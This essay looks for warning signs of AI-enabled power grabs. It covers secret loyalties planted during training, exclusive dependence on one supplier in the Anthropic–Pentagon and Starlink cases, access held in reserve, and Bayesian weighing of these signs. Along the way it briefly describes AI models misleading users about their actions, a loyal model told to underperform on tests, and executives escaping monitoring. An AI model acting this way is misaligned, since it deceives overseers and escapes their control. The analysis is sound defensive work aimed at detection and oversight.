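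Banerjee's argument also suggests that unexplained changes in the last weeks before a release deserve more suspicion than similar changes early in the training run. Later training can erase a loyalty planted early, so an attacker would prefer to act near the end or would have to make the loyalty resist further training. However, companies keep updating their models after release, so a model may have several of these final periods, or its training may have no clear end.

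The waiting argument holds only if the attacker is able to wait. An intelligence service with an agent inside a company today may not have one there in 2028, and an executive may fear losing his job. Forethought's note describes an attack that could suit them. A password would remove a model's safety restrictions, and an insider could later use it to help plant a loyalty in more capable successors. The only early trace might be one unexplained change to a model that the company has since retired, so developers should keep the training records of retired models.

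## Accumulating exclusive integration

Secret control over an AI system gives little power if the people who rely on the system can switch it off and use another. Under exclusive integration they can't, because important functions depend on one supplier's AI and no replacement is ready. The warning sign is that functions a state or an economy can't pause come to depend on the same supplier, one after another, while the options for switching disappear and nobody gives a good reason.

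A widely used AI system isn't necessarily exclusively integrated. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that eight of the ten biggest American companies use Claude, but a company that also uses a rival, or could manage for a week without either, doesn't depend on it in this sense. Ordinary vendor lock-in is closer to exclusive integration. A firm may need a year and a lot of money to change its payroll software, but it can keep the old program running until the new one works. With exclusive integration, the supplier may be able to change or end the service before the customer has a working replacement.

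### Why market concentration misses it

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among three suppliers scores about 3,333. American regulators consider any market above 1,800 highly concentrated, but 3,333 is still far below a monopoly's score, and a buyer with three suppliers might well feel safe.

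Suppose a government spends equally on suppliers A, B and C. A's system issues air defence warnings, B's pays benefits and C's chooses tax returns to audit. The index is 3,333, the same as if each supplier could do all three jobs. But if any one of them stops, one function has no supplier.

The index can also exaggerate a danger. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, which gives an index of at least 6,889. But an army that owns its chips can keep using them if Nvidia stops selling, so a cutoff would slow its expansion without disabling what it already has.

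### Three better measures

The first is the share of critical functions with a sole supplier:

sole-supplier share = critical functions with only one ready supplier / all critical functions

A second supplier counts as ready only if the customer has already approved, installed and tested its system for that function. The next measure is the time needed to replace the supplier, which means little until somebody compares it with the longest pause the function can tolerate. The last is whether the supplier can alter or withdraw the service remotely. Invented figures for the government with three suppliers might look like this:

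| Function | Only ready supplier | Time to replace | Longest tolerable pause | Remote alteration or withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence warnings | A | 9 months | Minutes | No |
| Benefit payments | B | 4 months | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Choosing tax returns to audit | C | 6 months | 1 year | Yes |

The sole-supplier share is 100 per cent, but the three dependencies are not equally dangerous. The government could replace C before the missing audits did much harm. B could stop payments at any time, and the government would have no replacement until about three and a half months after it could no longer tolerate the interruption. A can't access the running air defence system, so it has less power than the system's importance suggests. However, it could have built something into the system before delivery, or it could refuse to supply the next version.

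### Claude in the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best-documented case of exclusive integration with an AI supplier. Nothing suggests that either side was preparing a secret power grab, but in the lawsuits, both sides had to describe what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it.

In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with a ceiling of $200 million each. An index calculated from those ceilings would be 2,500. By February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was the only model available in classified systems, and the other three companies' models were available only in unclassified ones. For classified work alone, the index was 10,000.

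Claude reached those systems through Palantir, a defence software company. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Palantir's Maven platform, which supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon's leaders seem to have discovered their dependence by accident. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told Fortune (2026) that the question made the Pentagon's leaders realise they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

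The argument over terms had started the previous autumn. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments like Defense six months to do so. Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from dealing with it.

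### What each side said the supplier could do

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is static, and that the company could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It said its usage policy was a contract term that it had no technical means of enforcing, and that each new version was an entirely new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving.

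Judge Rita Lin found that the government had not rebutted this evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then, the government had dropped its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. So by the third measure, Anthropic had little power over the systems already running, even though it was the only supplier and the department needed months to replace it.

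A federal appeals court in Washington weighed the same facts differently under another law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the decision, explains that two of the three judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused a task during an operation, and it pointed to an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

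Whatever its merits in this case, the appeals court's point about training matters for hidden preparation because a supplier that plants a secret loyalty before delivery doesn't need remote access afterwards. Judge Lin observed that the government had not explained why testing before deployment would be inadequate. Lamerton and Roger's failed audits suggest that testing could miss a hidden loyalty, but this problem applies equally to every supplier, including the ones that replaced Anthropic.

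### How long replacement took

In March 2026, forecasts of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude ranged from almost no time to 18 months. A source close to Palantir calls swapping the models "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Pentagon users warned that the job could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). The estimates may differ because they cover different work. Installing another model is quick, but Palantir also had to rebuild the parts of Maven that engineers had designed around Claude.

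On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the order. Sources told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that such systems "are not just plug and play". This is a single case, and the conditions were unusual. The war with Iran gave the department a reason to go slowly, but it also had a presidential order and three large companies ready to take over the work.

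Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, says the change did not disrupt operations. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar was describing his own company's work, and outsiders can't check his account. If he is right, Maven no longer depends on a single model supplier, but it may still depend on Palantir, because all of these models reach Maven's users through its platform. An observer who counted only AI developers would record an improvement and miss this possible dependence.

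The legal position was still unsettled in November 2026. Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and it blocks the broader restrictions. But the Washington ruling of 25 September lets the department keep excluding Claude from its systems and defence contracts. Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

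People who worry about power grabs can read the dispute in opposite ways. A company with no rival in classified systems tried to set conditions on a government, which looks like an early form of the leverage that Stead and Hobbs expect from control of indispensable AI infrastructure. But the conditions were public and concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a leader planning to seize power would want. A sole supplier can restrain a government as well as threaten it, and the government's power to punish or compel the supplier matters as much as the supplier's leverage.

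### Starlink over Ukraine

Ukraine depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which decides where its terminals work and can change this remotely. This differs from the Pentagon's case, in which the supplier's degree of control mattered most.

The company sent terminals within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, at the request of a Ukrainian minister, and the army soon used them to direct artillery and drones. That September, Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on, that the Ukrainians had thought it was, and that Musk had refused an urgent request to enable it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX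 complicit in a major act of war.

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. About a hundred terminals reportedly lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is true, nearly three years passed before the public learned who had made the decision, and in the meantime soldiers who lost service could easily have blamed Russian jamming.

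Ukraine had no quick replacement for Starlink. Eutelsat, the European operator of the main rival network, had fewer than a thousand terminals there in April 2025, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink, according to Eutelsat's chief executive. Ukraine also could not compel an American company in the way Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic.

Musk was not trying to take over Ukraine, and he had arguments for caution, including the fear of a wider war. Without Starlink, the Ukrainian army would probably have been worse off from the start. The case shows how quickly emergency help can become a dependence that gives one person a say in military operations, without anyone planning it.

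### Ordinary reasons for having one supplier

The simplest reason for a ministry to give one company most of its work is that the company has a better product. A senior official in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. But quality doesn't explain why a ministry would refuse to retest the rivals a year later.

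Security clearance almost automatically creates exclusivity, because the process is slow and the first company to finish has the classified market to itself until others are cleared. Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance. If clearance delays explain a company's exclusivity, its rivals should be moving through the queue. They were in this case, and MeriTalk reports that Michael said the department had been working to diversify its suppliers. Exclusivity is more worrying if a rival's application stalls without explanation, or if people close to the incumbent help decide it.

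A small agency may also rely on one supplier because it cannot afford two integrations, two rounds of testing and staff who know both systems. An inspector could test this explanation by asking what a second supplier would cost and whether anyone has ever asked for a quote.

Some observations are harder to explain innocently. A supplier may refuse to let the customer take its prompts, workflows, records and custom training data to a competitor in a usable form. A contract may contain an exclusivity clause that the parties hid from the legislature or the auditors. Or officials may drop a second supplier that was working well, just as the first supplier's system takes on a function that can't be interrupted. Each can still have an ordinary cause, such as a badly drafted contract or a budget cut. They are more worrying when the same few people made all the decisions and can't explain them.

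Anthropic's conduct on at least one of these points is evidence that it was not deliberately trying to lock the department in. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it and Anthropic could not agree. Such an offer is easy to make, but a company trying to keep the department from leaving would have no reason to put it in writing.

### Buying from several suppliers

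Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, and to make sure that no single person can direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Using multiple providers makes any one of them quicker to replace and limits how many systems a loyalty planted in one provider's AI could affect.

Using several suppliers also adds risk, because each one is another way in. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being secretly compromised, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole system is compromised. With three, the chance that all of them are compromised falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Diversity therefore helps only if one compromised supplier isn't enough for a power grab. That condition is hard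 to meet if, as Davidson suggests, a tenth of the systems might be enough while the rest stayed passive, so the other suppliers' systems would at least have to raise the alarm.

AI developers may also be less independent of each other than they appear. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so models from three developers may run in one company's data centres. Running an openly available model on the government's own machines avoids that problem and prevents anyone from withdrawing the model remotely, but it doesn't protect against a loyalty that somebody planted before the model's release.

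Duplicating every system would be wasteful, so a government could keep a second supplier only for functions that can't safely pause for as long as it would take to replace the main supplier. The second supplier would regularly do a share of the work, perhaps a tenth, so that staff would know how to use its system and engineers would learn during normal operations whether it could take over. In the invented government above, benefit payments and air defence would need this arrangement, but tax audits would not.

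## Privileged access held in reserve

Reserve access is privileged access that its holder keeps but does not use in ordinary work and has not explained. A supplier that can switch off a ministry's AI has power over the ministry even if it never does so. The same is true of a person who can log in to a system, or run a model, that others can't. A group secretly preparing a power grab has good reason not to use such access until it acts.

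Some common arrangements resemble privileged access held in reserve for a power grab. Many organisations keep an emergency administrator account in case normal logins fail. It may go unused for a year, but the staff know it exists, somebody is responsible for it, and any login sets off an alert. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few customers before everyone else. Their access is privileged, but they use it and the developer has announced it.

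Forgotten permissions are hard to tell apart from access held in reserve. An employee who changes departments may keep her old access for years without using or explaining it, and on a list of accounts it will look the same as access a plotter has kept for later. Unlike the plotter, she does nothing to keep it and may not know she has it.

### Systems and capabilities

Reserve access can be to systems, such as administrator rights over a network or remote control of a machine, or to capabilities, such as an unreleased model or a version without the usual restrictions. In the Project Prometheus story, Reeves had both, because his drones would obey him over the generals and only he could consult his AI adviser.

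People tend to lose secret access to a system when its owners change passwords or replace equipment, so anyone who wants to keep that access has to come back and renew it, which leaves traces. A stored AI model needs no renewal and costs little to keep, so it may leave no trace until somebody runs it. It does lose its advantage as competitors catch up.

The reserve can also consist of computing power. Davidson and colleagues point out that the score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics test rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent when it had more computing power to work out its answers. An executive who can direct extra chips to his own questions could have a much more capable assistant than his staff have, even if everyone uses the same model. An inspector who asks only which models exist would miss this advantage.

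### Why disuse is informative

People usually want access so they can use it. An engineer repairs faults, a thief steals data to sell, and a spy reads documents. Access that takes money or effort to keep but produces nothing needs another explanation.

A simple calculation shows how much the holder must expect to gain. Let *c* be the monthly cost of keeping the access, including the risk of getting caught, and *b* the monthly benefit from ordinary use. Let *p* be the chance each month that the occasion for using it arrives, and *V* what the access would be worth on that occasion. Keeping it is worthwhile if

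b + pV > c

If the holder never uses the access, *b* is zero and *V* must exceed *c* / *p*. If upkeep costs the equivalent of $5,000 a month and the occasion comes about once in ten years, *p* is 1/120 and the holder must expect to gain more than $600,000 when it comes.

The formula doesn't show what occasion the holder is saving the access for. A company that maintains an emergency account also spends resources on access it hopes never to use, so it matters whether the holder has explained it. Forgotten permissions take almost no effort to keep, so an observer can learn little from their disuse. An observer can also be wrong about *b*. A careful spy may read messages without leaving a trace, and a criminal may be keeping the access only until he finds a buyer.

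### Volt Typhoon

The clearest known case of access apparently held in reserve involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese government. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI assessed "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. They thought its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage.

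The agencies' evidence included the hackers' choice of victims. Most were in communications, energy, transport and water, including on the Pacific island of Guam, and some were small organisations that served larger ones or important locations. The agencies also took into account that the hackers, once they had working accounts, explored the network and then did very little. Security companies likewise reported that the hackers stole login details but no other data.

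The group also worked to keep its access, returning to the same organisations over several years to check that it could still get in. At one victim it probably copied the central database of accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years, and at another it took the database twice in nine months. It had been present in some networks for at least five years. It moved towards equipment that controls physical processes, trying the manufacturers' default passwords. In one confirmed case it reached a control system and was in a position to reach a second.

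Together these facts make a stronger case than inactivity alone. A spy could lie low for months, but it is harder to see why one would keep renewing access to a water company's controls without taking anything. Still, the agencies were inferring purpose from conduct, and confidence in that inference grew over time. Bamber and Shelley (2026) note in *Major Cyber Incident* that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023 with only medium confidence. China's foreign ministry called the American claims extremely irresponsible and accused the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself, according to *FBI*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice that draws on Reuters.

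Research from October 2026 makes the distinction between sabotage and spying less clear. Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a network of hacked routers and other devices, which it calls Silent Train, that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its connections for about three years. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), the group kept this network for its most sensitive work, which included stealing data as well as maintaining access. The group often broke into the tools administrators use to manage a whole network, so it didn't have to move from machine to machine and left less evidence.

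Many of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, which would all be worth spying on. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that Lumen nevertheless thinks the focus on Hawaii, California and Texas reflects preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Lumen's lead researcher cautioned that the findings do not cover all of the group's activity. DiMolfetta's *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities had also been affected. In McLaughlin's *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (2026), American officials say that the same targets are valuable for intelligence and would also let an enemy cut off power or close ports.

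Holders may make some use of the access they keep in reserve, so an investigator learns more by comparing what they do with what the access would allow. For example, espionage against a defence contractor doesn't explain why the same hackers have a foothold in a water utility's control system.

Leaving the access unused also did not expose the group. The hackers used software already on the victims' machines, deleted selected logs, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. Doing little probably helped them stay hidden. The agencies recognised the pattern while responding to break-ins that were already known. A group preparing a power grab in its own country might have received its access legitimately, leaving no break-in to find.

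### Ruter's buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, set out to learn what a foreign manufacturer could do to its buses. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into underground mines, where outside signals could not reach them, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. This connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory the manufacturer could stop the bus. The VDL bus in the test had no remote updates. The buses' cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone.

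Yutong denied that it could control the buses. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it installed updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affected comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's controls. Yutong may be describing what its updates normally do, while Ruter tested what the connection would permit.

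Ruter found some evidence against a hidden purpose. The systems were "barely integrated", and electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports Ruter's view that anyone building a secret off switch would have hidden it better. Some later accounts claimed more than the test showed. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says Ruter concluded that the buses were a national security risk, but Ruter's own statement describes what the manufacturer could do in theory.

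On this evidence, the buses are a risk factor but not a case of reserve access. Yutong uses the connection for its declared purpose, although the same connection gives it the power to stop a bus. It would be more suspicious if Yutong refused to give up access to the battery controls after Ruter offered to install the updates itself, or if engineers found a second, undocumented connection.

Ruter could respond without determining what Yutong intended. The bus has only one connection to the outside, so Ruter can easily isolate it. Ruter is also building a way to delay incoming signals so that staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus, and it plans stricter security requirements for future purchases. Removing remote access altogether, as on the VDL bus, has the drawback that someone must update every vehicle by hand.

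### Restricted and shelved models at OpenAI

AI companies already hold back some of what their models can do, often for good reasons. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a useful example because the company said so much about the restriction. OpenAI had delayed the model that August because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

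OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one evaluation, it found and exploited two such flaws. OpenAI therefore gave the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations.

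For a while, a few people had a hacking tool that nobody else could use. But OpenAI had announced the restriction, the testers had work to do with the tool, and there was a plan to widen access. The announcement did not name the testers, so outsiders can't check who they are or what they did. The restriction would look more like reserve access if the same few people still had sole use of the tool long after Daybreak Blue was due to expand and nobody would explain why.

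OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes carried on without checking with them, even when using outside tools could be risky. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, which reports the interview, adds that OpenAI hopes to build future models from the same base model, the version that exists before the training that shapes its behaviour.

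A company that develops a model and doesn't sell it gives up revenue, so by the argument from disuse it needs a reason. OpenAI's reason, that the model deceives people, is credible partly because few companies would invent something so embarrassing about their own product. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the base model, which is an ordinary reason to keep it. A model that exceeds its instructions would also be an awkward tool for a conspirator.

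These reasons explain why the public can't use GPT-6.1 Astra, but not who at OpenAI still can. In Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, Jain says the company sets an extremely high standard when it ships a model to users. The remark doesn't cover what standard applies to staff. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it has universal monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and that an evaluation has to succeed before anyone uses the model internally. If "universal" includes the chief executive, the company has dealt with much of the danger, but this description comes from OpenAI itself.

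### Access without monitoring

Davidson and colleagues argue that senior people are most likely to escape controls on AI use. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict what ordinary employees can do with them. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access without monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse.

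These leaders might also be able to hide how good their models are. In April 2025, when the Forethought report appeared, companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, though some had made voluntary commitments. If the models were secretly loyal, the leaders could tell them to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate their abilities.

That would be very different from OpenAI's two cases, in which the public knows that the models exist and roughly why the company restricted them. People can't ask a company to explain a model they don't know exists. Even if the executive never used the access, an overseer couldn't confirm that without monitoring.

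An overseer could instead look for the exemption from monitoring. Somebody has to switch off monitoring for one account or set up a copy of the model outside the monitored system, and either step could leave a record. The motive may be innocent, since executives discuss lawsuits, takeovers and dismissals that their own security staff shouldn't read about. But the company could keep the logs sealed and let an independent person open them if a question arose. An executive would lose very little privacy by accepting sealed logs, so refusing them would be a stronger warning sign than the original request.

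This argument applies to AI considerably more capable than today's, and no one has documented an executive using a model this way. The argument also assumes that monitoring staff answer to the executive. If they report to someone he can't dismiss, he would have more trouble getting the exemption quietly.

### How much disuse is normal

Suppose an inspector finds that a ministry employee has used 40 of their 400 permissions in the past 90 days. Having 90% of permissions idle does not look alarming compared with what is usual, though it does in isolation.

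Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business software. Over 90 days, workers used 4 per cent of the permissions they had. Most did nothing in most applications, but those who did something still used only 17 per cent. The ministry employee used 10 per cent, which is above the overall average but somewhat low compared with active users, who would have used about 68 of her 400 permissions.

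Cloud systems, where organisations rent computing from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, show the same pattern. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that 1 per cent of permissions were in use. "Super admins", who can do anything to any resource, used under 2 per cent of theirs. More recently, Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* reported that 92 per cent of identities with sensitive permissions did not use them over 90 days. Despite the title, this is a share of identities, not permissions, and 87 per cent of these identities were machines, such as automated programs. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports that Unit 42, a security research team, examined more than 680,000 cloud identities and found that 99 per cent had excessive permissions.

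Apart from Microsoft's, most of these figures come from firms whose main business is fixing the problem, and Microsoft also sold a product for it. The figures also count different things, so averaging them would be misleading. Oso says its data come from companies that already take security seriously, which suggests that the share of unused access elsewhere could be even higher. But all the surveys found that most access goes unused, and Sonrai attributes this to mundane causes. Staff grant broad permissions when they set something up because they don't yet know what it will need, they copy old roles to save time, and projects end without anyone cleaning up.

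An unused permission is therefore almost useless as a warning sign. A departure from what is normal for the role is better evidence, especially if the holder has been renewing permissions that he doesn't use. The figures below for three people at the ministry are invented, except that the usual shares for the first two roughly follow Oso and Microsoft.

| Person | Granted | Used in 90 days | Share used | Usual share for the role | Unused permissions renewed |
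|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits analyst | 400 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 0 |
| System administrator | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 2% | 1 |
| Deputy director | 50 | 5 | 10% | 40% | 6 |

The administrator has by far the most idle access, but that is normal for the job, and the one permission he renewed belongs to a declared emergency account. The deputy director has the fewest idle permissions, so a ranking by number would put him last. He uses the same share of his permissions as the analyst, but colleagues at his level use four times that share. He has also renewed six permissions that he never uses. If those six let him change who approves updates to the ministry's AI, the inspector should ask him about them first.

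He may have a good answer. Ninety days is a short period, and he might need the permissions once a year to close the accounts. The inspector would also want to know how much people in his role vary, since she can't judge from an average alone whether 10 per cent is rare.

She could test his answer by suspending the permissions, as long as he could quickly get them back for a stated task. Sonrai sells a system that works like this and reports that its customers receive an average of six requests to restore access in 90 days. If that is right, people don't miss most idle access. Someone who had forgotten his permissions would probably not notice, and someone with a yearly task would ask for them when it came round. If the deputy director demanded all six permissions back at once and named no task, that would be much harder to explain than his not having used them.

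Normal patterns of access will change. Sonrai measured its 92 per cent before companies began using AI agents at the current rate, and agents often receive more access than their work requires. Oso expects agents to try out permissions that human employees would leave alone. Overseers will need up-to-date figures for each role, separated into people and AI agents, to avoid judging accounts against outdated norms.

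## Reading the signs together: false alarms, base rates and evasion

Each of the four signs has common innocent causes, so one sign alone is weak evidence of a planned power grab. Several signs in the same organisation can be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how often honest organisations show the same combination.

### The signs under each pattern

The table compares the four signs and the main signs on the existing lists under each of the three patterns. The entries for coups and erosion mostly follow past cases, but those for hidden preparation are inferences because no case is on record.

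| Sign | Coup | Democratic erosion | Hidden preparation, then sudden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained concentration of update authority | Little change beforehand; plotters may seize control rooms on the day | Loyal appointees gain control, usually through a public reorganisation | A few people gain control while the official rules stay the same |
| Opacity about training changes | Unlikely to matter | Overseers lose the legal right to ask, which leaves a public record | Overseers keep the right to ask but get vague answers |
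| Exclusive integration | Matters only if the army already depends on one system | Contracts go to the government's allies, and competitors complain | One supplier takes on more functions that can't pause, each for a plausible reason |
| Reserve access | Plotters keep loyal units ready, usually not for long | Rare, since officials tend to use new powers soon after getting them | Someone keeps and renews access for months or years without using it |
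| Poverty, past coups, unstable government | Usually present | Often absent | Possibly absent, since rich countries may adopt advanced AI first |
| Approaches to officers, troop movements | Present, from months to hours before | Rare | Few or none, unless the group also needs soldiers or police |
| Attacks on courts, media and electoral rules | Not needed beforehand | The main sign, often visible for years | Not needed, though a group might weaken the inspectors |
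| Falling democracy scores | Mostly after the event | Gradual, during the decline | Mostly after the event |

The signs in the last four rows mostly depend on people whom a takeover recruits, threatens or removes. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* quotes David Hume's remark that political leaders have nothing to support them but opinion. If automation ends leaders' dependence on opinion, as Ball fears, observers will learn less from the rows about people and will have to rely more on the rows about AI systems.

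The columns can also overlap. A government might first use erosion to remove troublesome inspectors and then build up hidden control, so an observer who has found ordinary erosion should still look for hidden control.

### Project Prometheus, stage by stage

The four signs would have appeared at different times and to different people in Reeves's story. The reading below adds an auditor who isn't in the story and who has a legal right to see the project's records.

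When the government merged all frontier AI development in 2030, an outsider could have seen almost everything that mattered, including the end of competition and the breadth of Reeves's powers. An employee would also have known who approved changes to the models. An auditor could have asked when Reeves's powers expired and who could overrule him, but all these facts were still only risk factors.

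While Reeves was replacing his researchers, outsiders might have noticed departures and a halt in hiring, but any organisation that automates its work would show the same signs. The researchers were much better placed because they knew which decisions no longer needed a second person, though secrecy rules may have stopped them from telling anyone after they left. An auditor could have seen the quorum fall. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research wants the government to receive reports on how much of their AI development companies have automated. Such reports would have recorded this stage as it happened.

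Reeves then consulted an AI adviser that nobody else could use. Outsiders would have seen nothing. Someone running the servers, if people still did that job, might have noticed a model with only one user. An auditor could have found an unmonitored account or computing time not accounted for by any project.

Only machines received the order to plant the secret loyalty, so no employee could have reported it. The security testers examined the finished systems and missed the loyalty. An auditor's best chance of detecting it was to find a training change in the log with no stated purpose and no human approver. If Reeves's own AI systems kept the log, the auditor would have needed a separate source, such as the data centre's record of computing time.

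The military deployed the project's drones, tanks and communication networks publicly, so outsiders could again see a good deal. An officer could have asked what would replace them if they failed. An auditor could have asked a unit to work without them for a week and discovered that it couldn't. Testing whether the drones obeyed the generals would have been useless, because they always did until the day of the power grab.

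Then the robots surrounded the White House, and everyone could see what was happening. Powell and Thyne could have coded it without difficulty.

The early stages of the story look more sinister than they were because readers know how it ends. An honest director might also have accepted broad powers, automated the research and supplied the whole army. An auditor who visited both this project and an honest director's would have found no difference until the private adviser appeared, and might have found little even then.

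### From a base rate to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an organisation showing the signs is really preparing a power grab. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier an observation is if the organisation is preparing a grab than if it isn't. Suppose that 1 organisation in 1,000 is preparing one, so the odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that the ratios are 3 for concentrated update authority, 2 for opacity about training, 2 for exclusive integration and 3 for reserve access. All these numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them. If the signs are independent, an observer who sees all four can multiply the ratios:

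3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36

The odds become 36 to 999, a probability of 36 / 1,035, or about 3.5 per cent. The four signs make a plot almost 35 times as likely as before, but about 28 of every 29 organisations that show all four are innocent.

### One cause for all four signs

Multiplying is only correct if one sign doesn't make the others more likely, both among honest organisations and among plotters. Tighter security breaks this condition. A single break-in may produce four signs at once if the company responds by letting fewer people change its models, no longer describing its training, telling customers to use only the one supplier that has clearance, and keeping its strongest model for a few staff.

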